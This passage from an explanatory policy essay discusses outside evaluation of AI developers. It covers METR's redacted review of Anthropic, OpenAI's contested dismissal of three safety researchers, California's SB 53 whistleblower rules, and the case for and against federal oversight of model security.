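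Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research are the kind of algorithmic insight that RAND advises companies to protect. But Anthropic decided what to remove, and readers cannot check METR's reasoning without the redacted evidence.

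METR still criticised the company despite the redactions. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that sees confidential data and can publish unwelcome conclusions is much more useful to outsiders than one that can only confirm the company's account, though readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

A regulator could reduce that problem by reading the full version and saying publicly whether the redactions hid anything that would change the conclusion. The EU Code gives the AI Office something close to this power over developers' own reports. California's redaction rule requires companies to keep the originals of documents they publish to comply with the law, but the state does not automatically receive them.

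METR's assessment covered the pace of research and did not test whether Anthropic could catch a dishonest employee. An evaluator with similar access could study that question. It would need to see records of past investigations, including those that ended in a quiet dismissal, but the company would have good reasons to redact names and detection methods.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain how the company's systems really work. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

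OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. METR published its findings on OpenAI's monitoring 13 days after the announcement.

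Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI had given METR deep access, but that does not mean every employee could send it any document through any channel. A company that protects research secrets has to apply its rules to safety researchers too, because otherwise a thief could claim to be helping an evaluator. But almost any frank conversation about a security flaw involves sensitive information, so if managers can decide afterwards that an employee shared it in the wrong way, they can punish employees for honesty as easily as for carelessness.

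To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, what permission they had, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches. Whichever account is right, a clearer arrangement would have helped. A company and its evaluator could agree in writing which employees may talk, about what, and through which channel, and have someone outside management settle disputes.

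### Who may speak, and to whom?

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but its list of protected disclosures does not include talking to METR, a private organisation. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which could include many safety researchers. The law protects them when they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in the same protected group who has the authority to investigate.

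The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who is dismissed and sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason. It might cite a breach of its information rules, and the employee could reply that the company had ignored the same breach by others.

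Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who makes one. Directors and officers receive the reports at least once a quarter, but anyone accused in a report does not receive it. An engineer can therefore tell the board about an executive's secret account without the executive seeing the complaint.

Many people with useful information have less protection. Lawmakers removed contractors from this part of SB 53, although a contractor's access was central to the reported Mythos Preview breach. Employees outside the safety and security teams can still use California's general whistleblower law. In the EU Code, a promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities appears only as one example of a healthy "risk culture".

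Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. A regulator that received the same warning could have questioned the company before the damage, whereas a court usually gets involved afterwards. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident, and the lawsuit may make public internal documents that no safety law required the company to publish.

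### Should Washington take charge?

Feldman and colleagues proposed the federal responsibility in November 2026, and the best reason for it is that a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If a spy stole a model that could plan cyberattacks, the developer would lose some of its lead, but hospitals and banks might suffer the attacks. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on security. Another reason is that the government has intelligence about foreign agents.

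A larger federal role would be risky because federal officials would gain access to the models and could misuse them, as company staff could. The government also has its own interests in how companies run their models. HSF Kramer describes it as seeking "unfettered access to and control over AI for its own use", and notes that it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its technology. An agency with power over a developer's security could use a supposed security failure to get its way in an unrelated dispute.

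Outside checks also face practical objections. Trump said after the September meeting that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. Complexity is a reason to hire capable evaluators, and METR's work shows that outsiders can find real flaws within weeks. The speed of change is a better argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute. Congress could instead require developers to stop specified kinds of insider and let a regulator update the tests.

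Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants strong legal liability as well as regulation. Liability would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause without giving officials day-to-day control. Liability works less well against secret theft, because victims of an attack may never learn that a stolen model made it possible.

The government can check the companies' security without running it. A regulator could set minimum controls, inspect the logs and stage tests, while a separate body decided what the government itself may do with the models. Splitting the two jobs would make it harder for officials to turn an inspection into a demand for access.
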